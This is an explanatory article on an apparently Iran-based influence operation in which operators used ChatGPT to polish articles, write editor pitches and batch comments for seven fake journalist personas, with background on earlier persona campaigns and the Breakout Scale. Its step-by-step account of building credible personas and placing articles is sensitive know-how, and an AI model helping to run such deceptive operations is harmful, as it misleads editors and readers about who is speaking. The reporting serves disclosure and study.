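# Bogus Bylines: the Iran-based operation that placed nearly 100 articles under seven fake journalists' names

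## Fake journalists before July 2025, and Iran's earlier operations with ChatGPT

Bogus Bylines is a covert influence operation that unidentified people in Iran ran using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. They invented seven Western freelance writers and, from July 2025, placed nearly 100 articles under those names in real online publications. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts involved and disclosed the case on 8 October 2026. Before the operation began, people had been fooling editors with invented journalists for years, and Iranian groups had been using ChatGPT to produce propaganda since at least the spring of 2024, though hardly anyone read it.

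A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) defines the term in nearly the same way. The deception is about who is speaking and what they want, so an opinion piece can be part of such an operation even if every sentence in it is accurate.

Many operations use personas, which are invented people with names, biographies and often social media accounts. A persona has to build its own audience on social media, but an article in an existing publication reaches that publication's readers and gives the persona some of the publication's credibility. Such an article is called a placed article if the people behind the persona don't control the publication. It can spread further through syndication, in which one article is supplied to several publications, often by a distributor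 that editors already trust. One editor's mistake can therefore put the same article on other sites.

### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders rarely know what an influence operation was trying to achieve, so it is hard to judge whether it succeeded. In *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Ben Nimmo proposed measuring how far the material travels beyond the accounts that first posted it, which is easier to observe. Nimmo was then director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social media networks. He later became a principal investigator at OpenAI, which rates the operations it finds on this scale.

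An investigator using the scale counts platforms and communities. Platforms include X and Facebook, but also newspapers and celebrities' public statements. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Nimmo gave the examples below in an essay for a guide to investigating influence operations by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022).

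| Category | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform and one community | Twitter bots repeat a message and retweet one another, and no other users retweet them |
| 2 | Several platforms without any spread beyond the original community, or several communities on a single platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
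| 3 | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the material on each | In late 2020 content from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, began to spread among influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela |
| 4 | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media, outside social media | In 2017 the Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in an article about Starbucks |
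| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity, politician or other person with a large following | Jeremy Corbyn, then the UK opposition leader, unveiled documents leaked by Secondary Infektion shortly before the 2019 election |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had run |

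An operation can reach Category Four when a newspaper passes its material on to people who would not otherwise have seen it, without questioning where it came from, even if the newspaper disagrees with the material. A long operation can receive different ratings at different times. Most Spamouflage videos failed to spread, but Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one to 1.7 million followers, and Nimmo rated that one episode Category Five.

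The scale measures what Nimmo called "potential impact", not persuasion. People have to see an operation's content to be persuaded by it, but seeing it may not persuade them. To learn whether anyone changed their mind, researchers would need much more data and would have to do the work afterwards. A 2026 paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, adds that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but poorly suits those that don't aim for wide exposure, which might include patiently cultivating one editor.

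Placed articles are also hard to rate because Nimmo's essay sets no minimum readership for a mainstream outlet. Nimmo counted it as a Category Four breakout when Indian Chronicles repeatedly placed articles in ANI, an Indian news agency that supplies other media. If any published op-ed counts the same way, a persona can skip the lower categories with one article on a small opinion site, which may have only a few hundred readers who already agree with one another. Investigators therefore have to judge whether an outlet counts as mainstream, including when they rate Bogus Bylines.

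### Invented writers before the chatbots

In late February 2016, CounterPunch, a left-leaning American opinion site, received an email from "Alice Donovan", who claimed to be a beginner freelance journalist. The FBI was tracking Donovan as a suspected Russian persona, according to a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Kremlin trolls burned across the Internet as Washington debated options* (2017). Donovan's first articles were not especially political. As the 2016 US election approached, Donovan's articles became critical of Hillary Clinton, and later ones attacked American policy in Syria.

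CounterPunch's *Go Ask Alice* (2017), written by the editors who fell for the deception, gives the fullest account of how it worked. They ran five Donovan articles between April 2016 and October 2017, all submitted by email and none paid for. They tried to speak to the author only after a Washington Post reporter telephoned in November 2017, and they got no answer. Their search found 28 stories under the byline on more than a dozen websites, and a Twitter account with 49 followers, many of them bots. They also noticed that Donovan would have met one of the Washington Post's tests for checking freelancers, a distinctive online footprint, which grew with each article a site accepted.

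Then they searched Google for passages from the articles. A piece on an American-led airstrike in Syria matched, word for word, one that two other sites had published under the name Sophie Mangal. The editors recognized the name because Mangal had sent CounterPunch dozens of articles over the previous year. They had rejected all of them, largely because the prose was awkward.

Graphika later confirmed the FBI's suspicion, describing Donovan as a persona of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which had also used it to create a Facebook page for DCLeaks, an outlet for hacked documents. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* describes the same practice in other GRU operations and calls it narrative laundering. The GRU set up think tanks and media outlets to publish a story first, invented people to be its authors,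 and relied on sympathetic publications to spread it more widely. CounterPunch thought Donovan had a fairly limited audience on a few scattered websites, and found no sign that Russian state media or bot networks had promoted the articles.

Meanwhile, personas promoting Iran's interests were writing to American newspapers. The cybersecurity firm FireEye described them in May 2019, in findings that CybersecAsia published as *Research report links social media impersonation of US politicians to Iranian interests*. Most of FireEye's evidence concerned fake Twitter accounts, some impersonating Republican candidates for Congress. But some of the personas had also placed letters, guest columns and blog posts in American and Israeli outlets, the earliest in 2015. Personas changed their stated home town to suit the newspaper. One claimed to live in Seattle when writing to the Seattle Times and in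 Baytown, Texas, when writing to The Baytown Sun. In at least two cases, different personas signed identical or nearly identical letters in different papers. "John Turner" kept a blog on The Times of Israel's website for almost two years.

FireEye did not say how many pieces were published. Most appeared in small local outlets, and Roll Call's *Iranians set up fake social media accounts to influence 2018 midterms* (2019) reports that a handful of local American newspapers printed the letters. The subjects included the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, American relations with Israel and American policy towards Iran.

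FireEye was much less sure about attribution, the judgement of who ran or paid for an operation. Its researchers Revelli and Foster (2020) recalled in *"Distinguished Impersonator" Information Operation That Previously Impersonated U.S. Politicians and Journalists* that in May 2019 the company had only "low confidence" that the network was organised in support of Iranian interests. By 2020 it had somewhat more evidence. Personas in the network were posting clips of interviews with Western academics and activists, and some of the same clips appeared on the website of the Tehran Times, in certain cases before the personas posted them. The newspaper's owner answers to Iran's supreme leader, so the shared clips point towards Iran, although they do not identify who ran the personas.

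In July 2020, The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* exposed a much larger set of placed articles. At least 19 personas had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications over about a year. The articles praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a harder line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. The publications included the Washington Examiner, Newsmax, The Jerusalem Post and the South China Morning Post. The Daily Beast did not establish who was responsible.

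Most of the personas claimed to be political consultants or freelance journalists in European capitals, with LinkedIn pages that listed false degrees and jobs. Whoever ran them stole profile photographs from real people, then cropped and mirrored them so that a reverse image search would miss the originals. A few faces appear to be AI-generated, and a dentist who examined one for The Daily Beast doubted that the teeth belonged in that mouth. The personas also wrote for two websites, The Arab Eye and Persia Now, which looked independent of each other but shared a Google Analytics account and an IP address. Articles on these sites gave each persona published work to show other editors.

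None of their Twitter accounts gained more than a few dozen followers, but Ryan Fournier, a co-founder of Students for Trump with nearly a million Twitter followers, recommended one of their articles, and a French senator praised another. Fournier's post looks like a Category Five moment on Nimmo's scale. The article he recommended was in a real magazine, Human Events, and the persona's own following played no part.

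Yahoo News had carried one of the articles through a content-sharing arrangement with The National Interest, a foreign policy magazine. When the magazine deleted the article, Yahoo had to delete its copy too. The Washington Examiner replaced its article with a note, while Newsmax removed everything without explanation. Human Events kept its piece and adopted the argument as its own. International Policy Digest had already withdrawn an article by one persona in September 2019 because of its sourcing, but by November it was publishing a different persona from the same network.

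This network placed more than 90 articles in about a year, close to the later Bogus Bylines total, and did so more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Although it used 19 personas, compared with seven in Bogus Bylines, a determined group could evidently supply editors with that much passable English without a chatbot.

### Iran's first operations with ChatGPT

The first Iranian group that OpenAI reported for this kind of misuse was the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), which had drawn researchers' attention since 2018. The FBI had seized several of its web domains in 2020. According to OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024), people linked to the group were using ChatGPT to write and proofread long articles in English and French, along with headlines and subject tags. The articles attacked the United States and Israel and praised Iran and its allies. They usually appeared on IUVM's website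 the day after ChatGPT produced them.

One set of tags on the site included ChatGPT's reply to the person who had asked for them, which suggests that the group was copying text automatically or that nobody was reading it. The operation also seemed to have few readers. OpenAI found IUVM accounts on TikTok and on the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, with 10, 76 and 274 followers respectively. It rated the operation Category Two, for activity on several platforms with no breakout on any of them.

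Storm-2035 was more ambitious. Microsoft wrote about some of its websites in early August 2024, and a week later OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts working for the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reports that the operation used ChatGPT to write articles on American politics and world events for five websites that posed as news outlets, some progressive and some conservative. It also used ChatGPT to write short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram, sometimes by rewording other users' posts. Some of the X accounts posted against Kamala Harris and others against Donald Trump. The accounts also posted about fashion and beauty, possibly to look like ordinary people.

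Storm-2035 also drew almost no response. Most of its social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign of anyone sharing its articles on social media. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Two.

OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) gave a longer account that October. The articles were typically 700 to 900 words long. Because OpenAI could see the ChatGPT accounts, it was able to connect the websites with the social media personas, which nobody had done before. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022. One user had also asked ChatGPT for an article claiming that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find that article online, and it may have been meant for the user's boss.

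The same operation had resumed in a reduced form by June 2025. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the users wrote their requests in Persian and asked for tweets in English or Spanish, usually a dozen at a time. Accounts on X posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela then posted the tweets. Many of the accounts had profile pictures of young women with a phone or another object hiding the face, and some of the pictures seem to have come from Pinterest. The accounts supported Scottish independence, Irish reunification and Latino rights, and claimed that Iran's military strength had forced Washington to negotiate. One account devoted mainly to Scotland once posted in Spanish about Gaza.

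A typical tweet from this batch had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, down from Category Two for the earlier operation. Neither operation had found an audience, and the lower rating mostly reflects the use of fewer platforms. The earlier operation had used websites, X and Instagram, while OpenAI could find the new comments only on X. The company thought the people behind them were now taking more care to keep different kinds of work separate.

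These assessments come from OpenAI, whose product the groups were using, and likes and views are a poor measure of influence. But the numbers are so low that the conclusions would hardly change even if many readers went uncounted.

### Nimmo's argument about distribution

IUVM was one of five operations that OpenAI made public in May 2024. Two of the others were Russian, one was Chinese, and an Israeli company called STOIC ran the fifth. All five had used OpenAI's models to write more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone, but OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) rated none of them above Category Two.

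Nimmo's explanation, in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), was that a group can generate as much content as it likes but will struggle to get its message across without a believable channel for reaching readers. He told Axios in *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) that the hardest part of a foreign campaign was still getting it to spread into the mainstream. Just over four months and several more operations later, he said in Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) that the groups were experimenting with AI, but that OpenAI had seen no evidence of a meaningful breakthrough in building audiences.

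The evidence from 2024 supports Nimmo's argument where writing and distribution are separate jobs, as they were for IUVM and Storm-2035. Both published on their own websites and accounts, and better articles would not have brought them visitors. For a freelancer the two jobs are harder to separate, because an editor reads the article before deciding whether to publish it. CounterPunch had turned Sophie Mangal away mainly for bad prose, which a chatbot can fix. It is less clear how much that helps, since the network that The Daily Beast exposed had got into 46 publications without a chatbot. This suggests that weak identity checks were letting personas in however their articles were written.

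OpenAI warned in its May 2024 report that operations like these might reach the higher categories, especially if journalists, influencers or politicians amplified them without knowing what they were. Iran's earlier operations with ChatGPT had made little attempt to get such amplification, but the operators of Bogus Bylines sought it by writing to editors.

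## July 2025: the seven personas and how ChatGPT helped them write and pitch

The earliest Bogus Bylines article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025. The company described the operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026). The false fronts were seven fake journalists, whose purpose was "to launder geopolitical, conflict-related messaging into their target audiences". Stauffer (2026) quotes this phrase, apparently from OpenAI, in *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Operation Using AI to Impersonate Journalists, Spread Disinformation*.

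Almost everything known about how the operators prepared the articles comes from OpenAI, which could read what they typed into ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot check this information. The articles, biographies and social media profiles were public, and reporters found some of them independently.

### The seven names

According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), the typical biography was that of a Western freelancer who wrote about wars, human rights and world politics. Noah Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand, but most of the others claimed to be American. Some news accounts print Hoskins's first name as "Evan", but the byline was Ervin.

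| Persona | Claimed home and profession | Known social media accounts | Reported outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ervin B. Hoskins | United States; freelance writer and peace activist | X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Middle East Monitor, Daily Kos, Port St. Joe Star |
| Michael Harrison | Probably the United States; freelance writer or commentator | Medium, X, Facebook | Middle East Monitor |
| Noah Lamington | New Zealand; freelance writer or commentator | None named | International Policy Digest |
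| Sophia Gonzalez | Probably the United States; freelance writer or commentator | None named | News Register |
| Ericka Feusier | Probably the United States; freelance writer or commentator | None named | Eurasia Review, Common Dreams, IA Forum |
| Jenny Williams | Probably the United States; freelance writer or commentator | None named | Middle East Monitor |
| Alice Johnson | Probably the United States; freelance writer or commentator | None named | Middle East Monitor |

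The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, a news article of 12 October 2026, describes a reporter's own search, which identified the outlets that published Lamington, Gonzalez and Feusier. Lamington's article, "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent", was about political insecurity in Israel and ran in International Policy Digest. Personas from the network that The Daily Beast exposed in 2020 had also fooled that outlet. Gonzalez wrote about diplomacy as "another weapon of war".

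Feusier appeared to have published extensively on insecurity in Iraq and unemployment in the United States, neither of which is an obvious subject for a campaign about Iran. These articles may have given the name a publishing record, as Alice Donovan's early off-topic articles did, although bad news about the American economy could also have been part of the campaign's message.

Middle East Monitor, a website that describes itself as supporting the Palestinian cause, published at least 21 articles by the personas, including Hoskins, Harrison, Williams and Johnson. The count comes from *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that appears to draw on the Washington Post's reporting. The site's readers would have had no reason to doubt that these were four separate people with similar views, an impression a single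 persona could not have given.

### How the parts supported one another

Hoskins has the best-documented biography. Middle East Monitor's author page, *Ervin Hoskins* (2026), describes Hoskins as "an American freelance writer, peace advocate and anti-war activist" concerned with justice, equality and international affairs. It mentions no employer, university, home town or earlier publication. A reporter could disprove the 2020 personas' false degrees and jobs with a few phone calls, but Hoskins's biography contained almost nothing to disprove and was not unusual for a freelancer.

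Mina, citing OpenAI's findings, reports that ChatGPT wrote Harrison's professional biography at the operators' request. It is not clear whether ChatGPT also wrote the other six personas' biographies.

According to OpenAI's online checker, the company's image tools generated the author photograph that ran with a Hoskins column in the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly. A generated face has no original for a reverse image search to find, unlike the stolen photographs in the 2020 network. The checker identifies the tool but not its user, so the result does not prove that the operators made the image with the same accounts they used for the articles. Middle East Monitor's author page had only a generic placeholder instead of a portrait.

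Social media profiles made the biographies more believable. An editor who looked up Hoskins could have found accounts on four networks, the page at Middle East Monitor and posts on Daily Kos, an American political site. All of these ultimately depended on what the operators said about Hoskins, though they would have seemed to confirm one another. A published article showed only that an editor had accepted the name, perhaps after finding the same profiles.

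Some of the personas' published work needed no editor's approval. Harrison had an account on Medium, where anyone can publish, and Hoskins's Daily Kos articles appeared in the community section, where staff do not review posts in advance. In search results, such articles can look much like ones an editor has chosen.

According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI noted that the newer personas closely resembled Donovan, whose online footprint had also grown with each accepted article. At least two of the newer personas also had profiles on several platforms.

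### Signs that pointed to Iran

Mina reports that location information displayed by some platforms indicated activity in Iran on Hoskins's accounts, which contradicted the persona's American biography. The Jerusalem Post says more broadly that the personas' accounts were run from Iran or elsewhere in West Asia.

The location data are strong evidence against the biography, although they do not show who the operators were or who they worked for. Location data can be wrong, particularly when people use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes an internet connection through another place and can hide where the user is. But people running a fake American from Iran would want the account to appear to be in the United States, and it is much harder to see why a real American writer's accounts would appear to be in Iran.

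It is unclear when the location information became visible, or whether any editor looked at it before publishing Hoskins's work. Other warnings came later. Harrison's name came up in March 2026, when Meta acted against an Iranian influence campaign, and Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account that August.

The operators took more care to hide their location from OpenAI, reaching ChatGPT through VPNs. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), a German summary of OpenAI's findings, also reports this. OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT from Iran, and anyone there would need a way around the block, so the VPNs were not necessarily a special precaution for this operation.

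The operators typed their instructions in Persian, as Storm-2035's had. Persian alone does not place a user in Iran, since people in Afghanistan and in emigrant communities around the world also speak it. It is stronger evidence of a link to Iran when combined with the location data from the social media accounts.

### From English draft to covering email

According to OpenAI, the operators started with an article already drafted in English. They gave the draft to ChatGPT and asked it to assess it against a particular outlet's submission guidelines, which tell outside writers what the outlet accepts, for example in length and subject matter.

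ChatGPT then suggested revisions, which the operators could approve. Once they were satisfied, they asked it for a covering email pitching the article to the outlet's editor. Mina and Сизов give these steps in the same order, and Iran Journal also says ChatGPT checked and revised the articles and wrote the letters to editors.

The operators were therefore preparing articles for particular editors. The personas FireEye described had changed their claimed home towns to suit local newspapers, but the Bogus Bylines operators changed the article itself to suit the publication.

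An editor often reads an unknown freelancer's covering email first, and clumsy English there could raise doubts about a polished article. By using ChatGPT for both the email and the article revisions, the operators could keep the language consistent even if their own English was poor. OpenAI's findings, as reported in the news, don't show how good their English was.

Most of these requests would have looked ordinary on their own. A real freelancer might ask a chatbot to check a column against a magazine's guidelines and help with the pitch. The deception was in the byline and the biography sent with the article.

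On 29 April 2026, Middle East Monitor published "Trump's Hormuz illusion" under the Hoskins byline. The article argued that American oil would not protect US households from the effects of the Iran war. It may have come from this process, but that is an inference, because the news accounts describe OpenAI's findings as a general routine and do not trace this article through it.

If the operators handled the article in the usual way, one of them connected to ChatGPT through a VPN and asked in Persian how well an existing English draft fitted Middle East Monitor's guidelines. ChatGPT proposed changes, and the operator approved them. The operator then asked ChatGPT to write an email to the editor and sent it with the article under Hoskins's name.

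Middle East Monitor created Hoskins's author page on the day the article appeared, which suggests it was the first the site had taken from this persona. On 17 June it published another, "When peace becomes a media battlefield", about how the media were presenting a possible end to the war. That article cited Reuters in its opening lines, as any commentator might. By the time the Florida weekly ran its Hoskins column in September, anyone searching for the name could have found both articles.

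### Who wrote the first drafts

It is not known who or what wrote the articles before the operators gave them to ChatGPT, and news accounts describe ChatGPT's role differently. Сизов calls the articles AI-generated. The Jerusalem Post says that the accounts used ChatGPT to generate content in Persian and English, but also that the operators used it to "improve" long articles and pitches. Mark (2026), in *Iranian campaign planted fake articles in real U.S. publications using ChatGPT*, uses the word "tweak" and mentions generation only for social media comments.

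The evidence that ChatGPT edited the articles is stronger than the evidence that it wrote them. In Mina's detailed account, the operators supplied English drafts, and even Сизов describes ChatGPT adjusting a draft to an outlet's requirements. The references to generated content may partly concern the comments, which the same ChatGPT accounts produced in both languages. AI may still have written some of the articles, because the operators could have pasted in drafts from another chatbot or from a separate ChatGPT conversation.

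The simplest possibility is that someone in the operation could draft articles in English and wanted help only with polishing them. The 2020 network had managed without a chatbot, so this would not have required unusual skill. Someone could also have written in Persian and had the text translated before it reached ChatGPT. Or the operators may have reused text from elsewhere, as in one of Donovan's articles, though none of the news accounts reports copied passages in the Bogus Bylines articles.

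Another company's AI model could also have written the drafts, in which case OpenAI would have seen only the finished text entered into ChatGPT. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several Iran-related operations had used its chatbot, Claude, so such groups were not relying on OpenAI alone. Mina found no evidence that the operations described by the two companies were connected.

Editors at Business Insider and Wired had already accepted articles that were probably written entirely by an AI model. In 2025, both publications removed the articles, which were credited to "Margaux Blanchard", an apparently fictitious freelancer. Editors' acceptance of the Bogus Bylines articles is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote them.

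It is also unclear how many of the articles the operators used ChatGPT for. OpenAI counted almost 100 published or syndicated under the seven names, but the operators may have prepared some of them without ChatGPT, or with accounts that the company never found. The count also excludes pitches that editors rejected, as CounterPunch had rejected Sophie Mangal's, so the operators may have sent out far more articles than they placed.

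## March to August 2026: the war, the articles and the social media comments

The United States and Israel began extensive airstrikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The strikes hit nuclear and military sites and killed Iranian leaders, as War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026) recounts. Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel, American forces in the region and targets in several Arab states. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, also dates the start of the war to 28 February. The personas' articles began to appear more often in March.

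### When the articles appeared

The earliest article OpenAI identified dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. News accounts of the company's findings give no monthly figures. Nearly 100 articles over 16 months is an average of about six a month, but Mina describes an increase in March. The war started halfway through the period, so if output had only doubled, for instance, the personas would have published about four articles a month before the war and eight a month afterwards. The real increase could have been smaller or much larger.

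| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The earliest article that OpenAI found appears |
| 28 February 2026 | The war begins |
| March 2026 | Articles start to appear more often |
| April 2026 | Middle East Monitor publishes a Harrison article about Iranian public opinion |
| 18 April 2026 | PeaceVoice, which supplies opinion articles to other publications, distributes a Gonzalez article about the causes of the war |
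| 29 April 2026 | Middle East Monitor publishes Hoskins's "Trump's Hormuz illusion" |
| 4 May 2026 | CounterPunch publishes the Gonzalez article |
| 17 June 2026 | Middle East Monitor publishes Hoskins's "When peace becomes a media battlefield" |
| 22 September 2026 | The Port St. Joe Star publishes a Hoskins column about what the war costs Americans |
| October 2026 | The latest article that OpenAI found appears |

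The July 2025 article came out a month after an earlier, 12-day war between Israel and Iran. That war may have prompted the operation, but news accounts don't give the article's subject, and OpenAI may have missed earlier articles.

It is also unclear why more articles appeared from March. The operators may have sent out more. But editors also had a new reason to want commentary on Iran, and they may have accepted pitches they would have turned down in January. OpenAI's total doesn't show how much each explanation contributed because it leaves out rejected articles.

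The total may also count some texts more than once, since it covers articles that outlets "published or syndicated". PeaceVoice distributed the Gonzalez article, and CounterPunch ran it 16 days later. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that LA Progressive, another left-leaning American site, also ran it. If OpenAI counted each appearance, the operators may have needed far fewer than 100 texts.

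### What the articles argued

Most of the articles were about the war, and many emphasised the harm it was doing to Americans, according to Сизов. In the Port St. Joe Star, for example, Hoskins warned readers that they would still be paying for the war after the fighting stopped. People in a small Florida town could accept that argument without sympathising with Iran.

Gonzalez's 842-word article, *The deception behind Trump's war on Iran* (2026), focuses more on who was to blame and argues that Americans had been misled into the war. It says that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had spent years presenting Iran as a military problem rather than a diplomatic one, and that sympathetic media had then made the bombing look like something Iranians wanted. Its main example is Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain that is critical of the Iranian government.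 The article cites Reuters, Axios, The Guardian and The Times of Israel, along with a poll in which 60% of Americans opposed the strikes. It ends by calling for a ceasefire, diplomacy, truthful reporting and the protection of civilians.

Harrison's article, *The Iranian people are not waiting to thank Trump*, makes much the same case with more qualifications. It appeared in Middle East Monitor, and QOSHE carries a copy. It argues that foreign attacks tend to push even a government's critics into defending their country. It concedes that night-time rallies in Iran did not prove a national consensus, because the crowds included officials and committed supporters, and that there were real concerns about Iran's nuclear programme and its cooperation with international inspectors. It repeats allegations that Iran International received Saudi funding but includes the channel's denial of outside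 interference. Some Iranian critics had linked parts of the exile media to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but the article says its author found no solid evidence that Mossad was in control.

The concessions make the author seem fair-minded, and an editor looking for crude propaganda would not have found it here. The concessions do little to weaken the operators' message, because the conclusion is still that Washington should stop listening to Netanyahu and negotiate.

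The two articles came out in the same month, and both use Reuters reporting to argue that Iranians had not welcomed the bombing. Both blame Netanyahu, then turn to Iran International and cite The Guardian on its alleged Saudi funding. Both also reject the idea of Iranians "lining up to thank Trump". That phrase could be a coincidence, or something many commentators were saying at the time, but together with the shared targets and sources it suggests that both articles came from the same writer or the same set of instructions.

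Different personas sometimes signed nearly identical text in the letters that FireEye described in 2019. The Gonzalez and Harrison articles share an argument, but most of their wording differs. CounterPunch connected Alice Donovan with Sophie Mangal by searching for copied passages, but that method would probably not have connected these articles. ChatGPT's revisions may account for some of the differences, although there is no evidence that the operators used it to disguise a common draft.

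Other articles were about Israeli and American politics. i24NEWS describes a Hoskins piece in Modern Diplomacy about France's decision to bar Itamar Ben Gvir, a far-right Israeli minister, from the country. The piece criticised Ben Gvir and Washington's response but expressed support for Israel's security. Lamington's article on the Netanyahu government examined an existing dispute in Israel over drafting ultra-Orthodox men into the army. An article in LA Progressive discussed whether the Gulf business ties of Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law, had affected American policy towards Iran.

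These subjects might have made the personas look like ordinary commentators. They also fit the rest of the campaign reasonably well, because each presents the American or Israeli government as divided, compromised or badly led.

### Whether the articles were true

Several news outlets described the articles as false. The Jerusalem Post called them "hoaxes" in one version of its headline and "disinformation" in another. Langmoen called them fake stories in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. Mina disagrees with these descriptions, arguing that an article can make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who prepared it. On this view, the operators deceived readers about the author, but not necessarily about anything else. The Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS found the arguments often nuanced and not uniformly hostile to Israel.

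"Fake" can mean that a byline is false or that an event was invented. OpenAI's report also covered a Russian operation in Latin America, which it named Dark Clark, and some of that operation's work can fairly be called a hoax. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, Antoniuk reports. They also claimed to have sent Peruvian schools an email, seemingly from the education authorities in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. Stories matching that claim appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The news accounts describe nothing comparable in the Bogus Bylines articles. Some of the harsher labels may come from confusing the two operations.

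The clearest falsehood in the Gonzalez article concerns its author. Near the end, Gonzalez claims to be writing "as an Iranian civilian voice", but a few lines below, the biography in CounterPunch's *The Deception Behind Trump's War on Iran* (2026) calls Gonzalez "an American activist and political analyst". PeaceVoice's version has the same contradiction. Both descriptions could fit an Iranian American, but neither biography mentions any connection with Iran.

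Perhaps the writer forgot which persona the article was for, or the draft began under another name. The operators were in Iran, so the sentence may be closer to the truth than the biography. The editors left the contradiction in place, as did ChatGPT's editing, if the operators used it on this article. More than eight years earlier, CounterPunch had published a long account of being fooled by Donovan.

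The most doubtful number in the article concerns Janfada, a campaign for Iranians to declare themselves ready to resist an American ground invasion. Gonzalez writes that, according to its supporters, more than 26 million people had volunteered, which would be more than a quarter of Iran's population. The attribution makes the sentence technically defensible, but the article gives no independent evidence for the number and then uses the campaign to argue that an invasion would meet mass resistance.

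Gonzalez is also less careful than Harrison with the same material. Harrison describes allegations about Iran International's Saudi funding and includes the channel's denial. Gonzalez leaves out the denial and says The Guardian had reported that the channel operated with Saudi backing. Gonzalez also accuses the channel of showing only grateful Iranians, but then mentions that it had reported anger, fear and a sense of abandonment too, which seems to be evidence against the accusation.

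Both articles are weakest on what Iranians thought of the war. Some people inside Iran welcomed the strikes. *An anguished debate among Iranians*, in New Lines Magazine, quotes messages from the writer's friends there, one of whom described Iranians continuing to celebrate the destruction of the regime. But a few messages cannot show what most Iranians believed, nor can the photographs of a Tehran rally that Gonzalez relies on. Public opinion is hard to measure in a country at war whose government punishes dissent.

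Harrison's article also omits the uprising of January 2026, in which the authorities killed protesters on a large scale, according to New Lines Magazine. The article argues that bombing makes Iranians more united, on the grounds that there was no sign of widespread protest against the government after Israel's attacks in June 2025. Even if that statement about 2025 was accurate, the omission would leave an American reader who had not heard of the uprising with a badly distorted picture of the months before the war. However, a real columnist with strong views might well have left out the same thing.

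Other writers were making parts of the argument under their own names. An opinion piece in Common Dreams says there is no question that Netanyahu and other Israeli leaders pushed the United States to join the attack. It quotes Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, saying that Washington had expected an Israeli strike to lead to attacks on American forces. But it differs from Gonzalez's account in arguing that American leaders were all too willing to start the war themselves. The Gonzalez article therefore took a side in an existing dispute, and a reader could have objected to its reasoning without suspecting the byline.

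So "hoax" fits the seven fake journalists much better than it fits these two articles, which are one-sided, sometimes careless with evidence, and built mostly from claims attributed to known news organisations. These are only two of nearly 100 articles, and others could contain outright inventions.

### The comments

The same ChatGPT accounts also produced social media comments in batches, which OpenAI calls "mass commenting". The accounts wrote in Persian and English, often switching languages within minutes, according to Iran Journal. This suggests that the same people, or at least people sharing accounts, were addressing Iranians and foreigners in the same session. Storm-2035 had also asked for tweets in batches, but in English and Spanish.

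The comments were blunter than the articles. They had little room for the concessions that made Harrison's article persuasive, and the operators had no editor to satisfy. Most portrayed the United States as the aggressor, Iran as the injured party standing up to it, and Israel as an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's report on OpenAI's findings. A smaller share dealt with American domestic politics.

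Some comments promoted articles that the operators had placed. This was sensible, since a link to an established publication looks more respectable than a link to an unknown website. The news accounts do not include the number of people who followed these links, but it was probably small because so few people noticed the comments.

The operators particularly targeted Iran International. According to Iran Journal, they used ChatGPT to write more than two dozen series of hostile replies in Persian to the broadcaster's posts. The news accounts do not include the total number of replies, which must have been considerably higher because each series contained several.

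The articles attacked the same broadcaster in English. Gonzalez and Harrison told foreign readers that Iran International misrepresented Iranian opinion, while the hostile Persian replies could make the channel's own audience think ordinary Iranians despised it. It is unclear from OpenAI's findings, as reported, whether the operators planned the articles and replies together.

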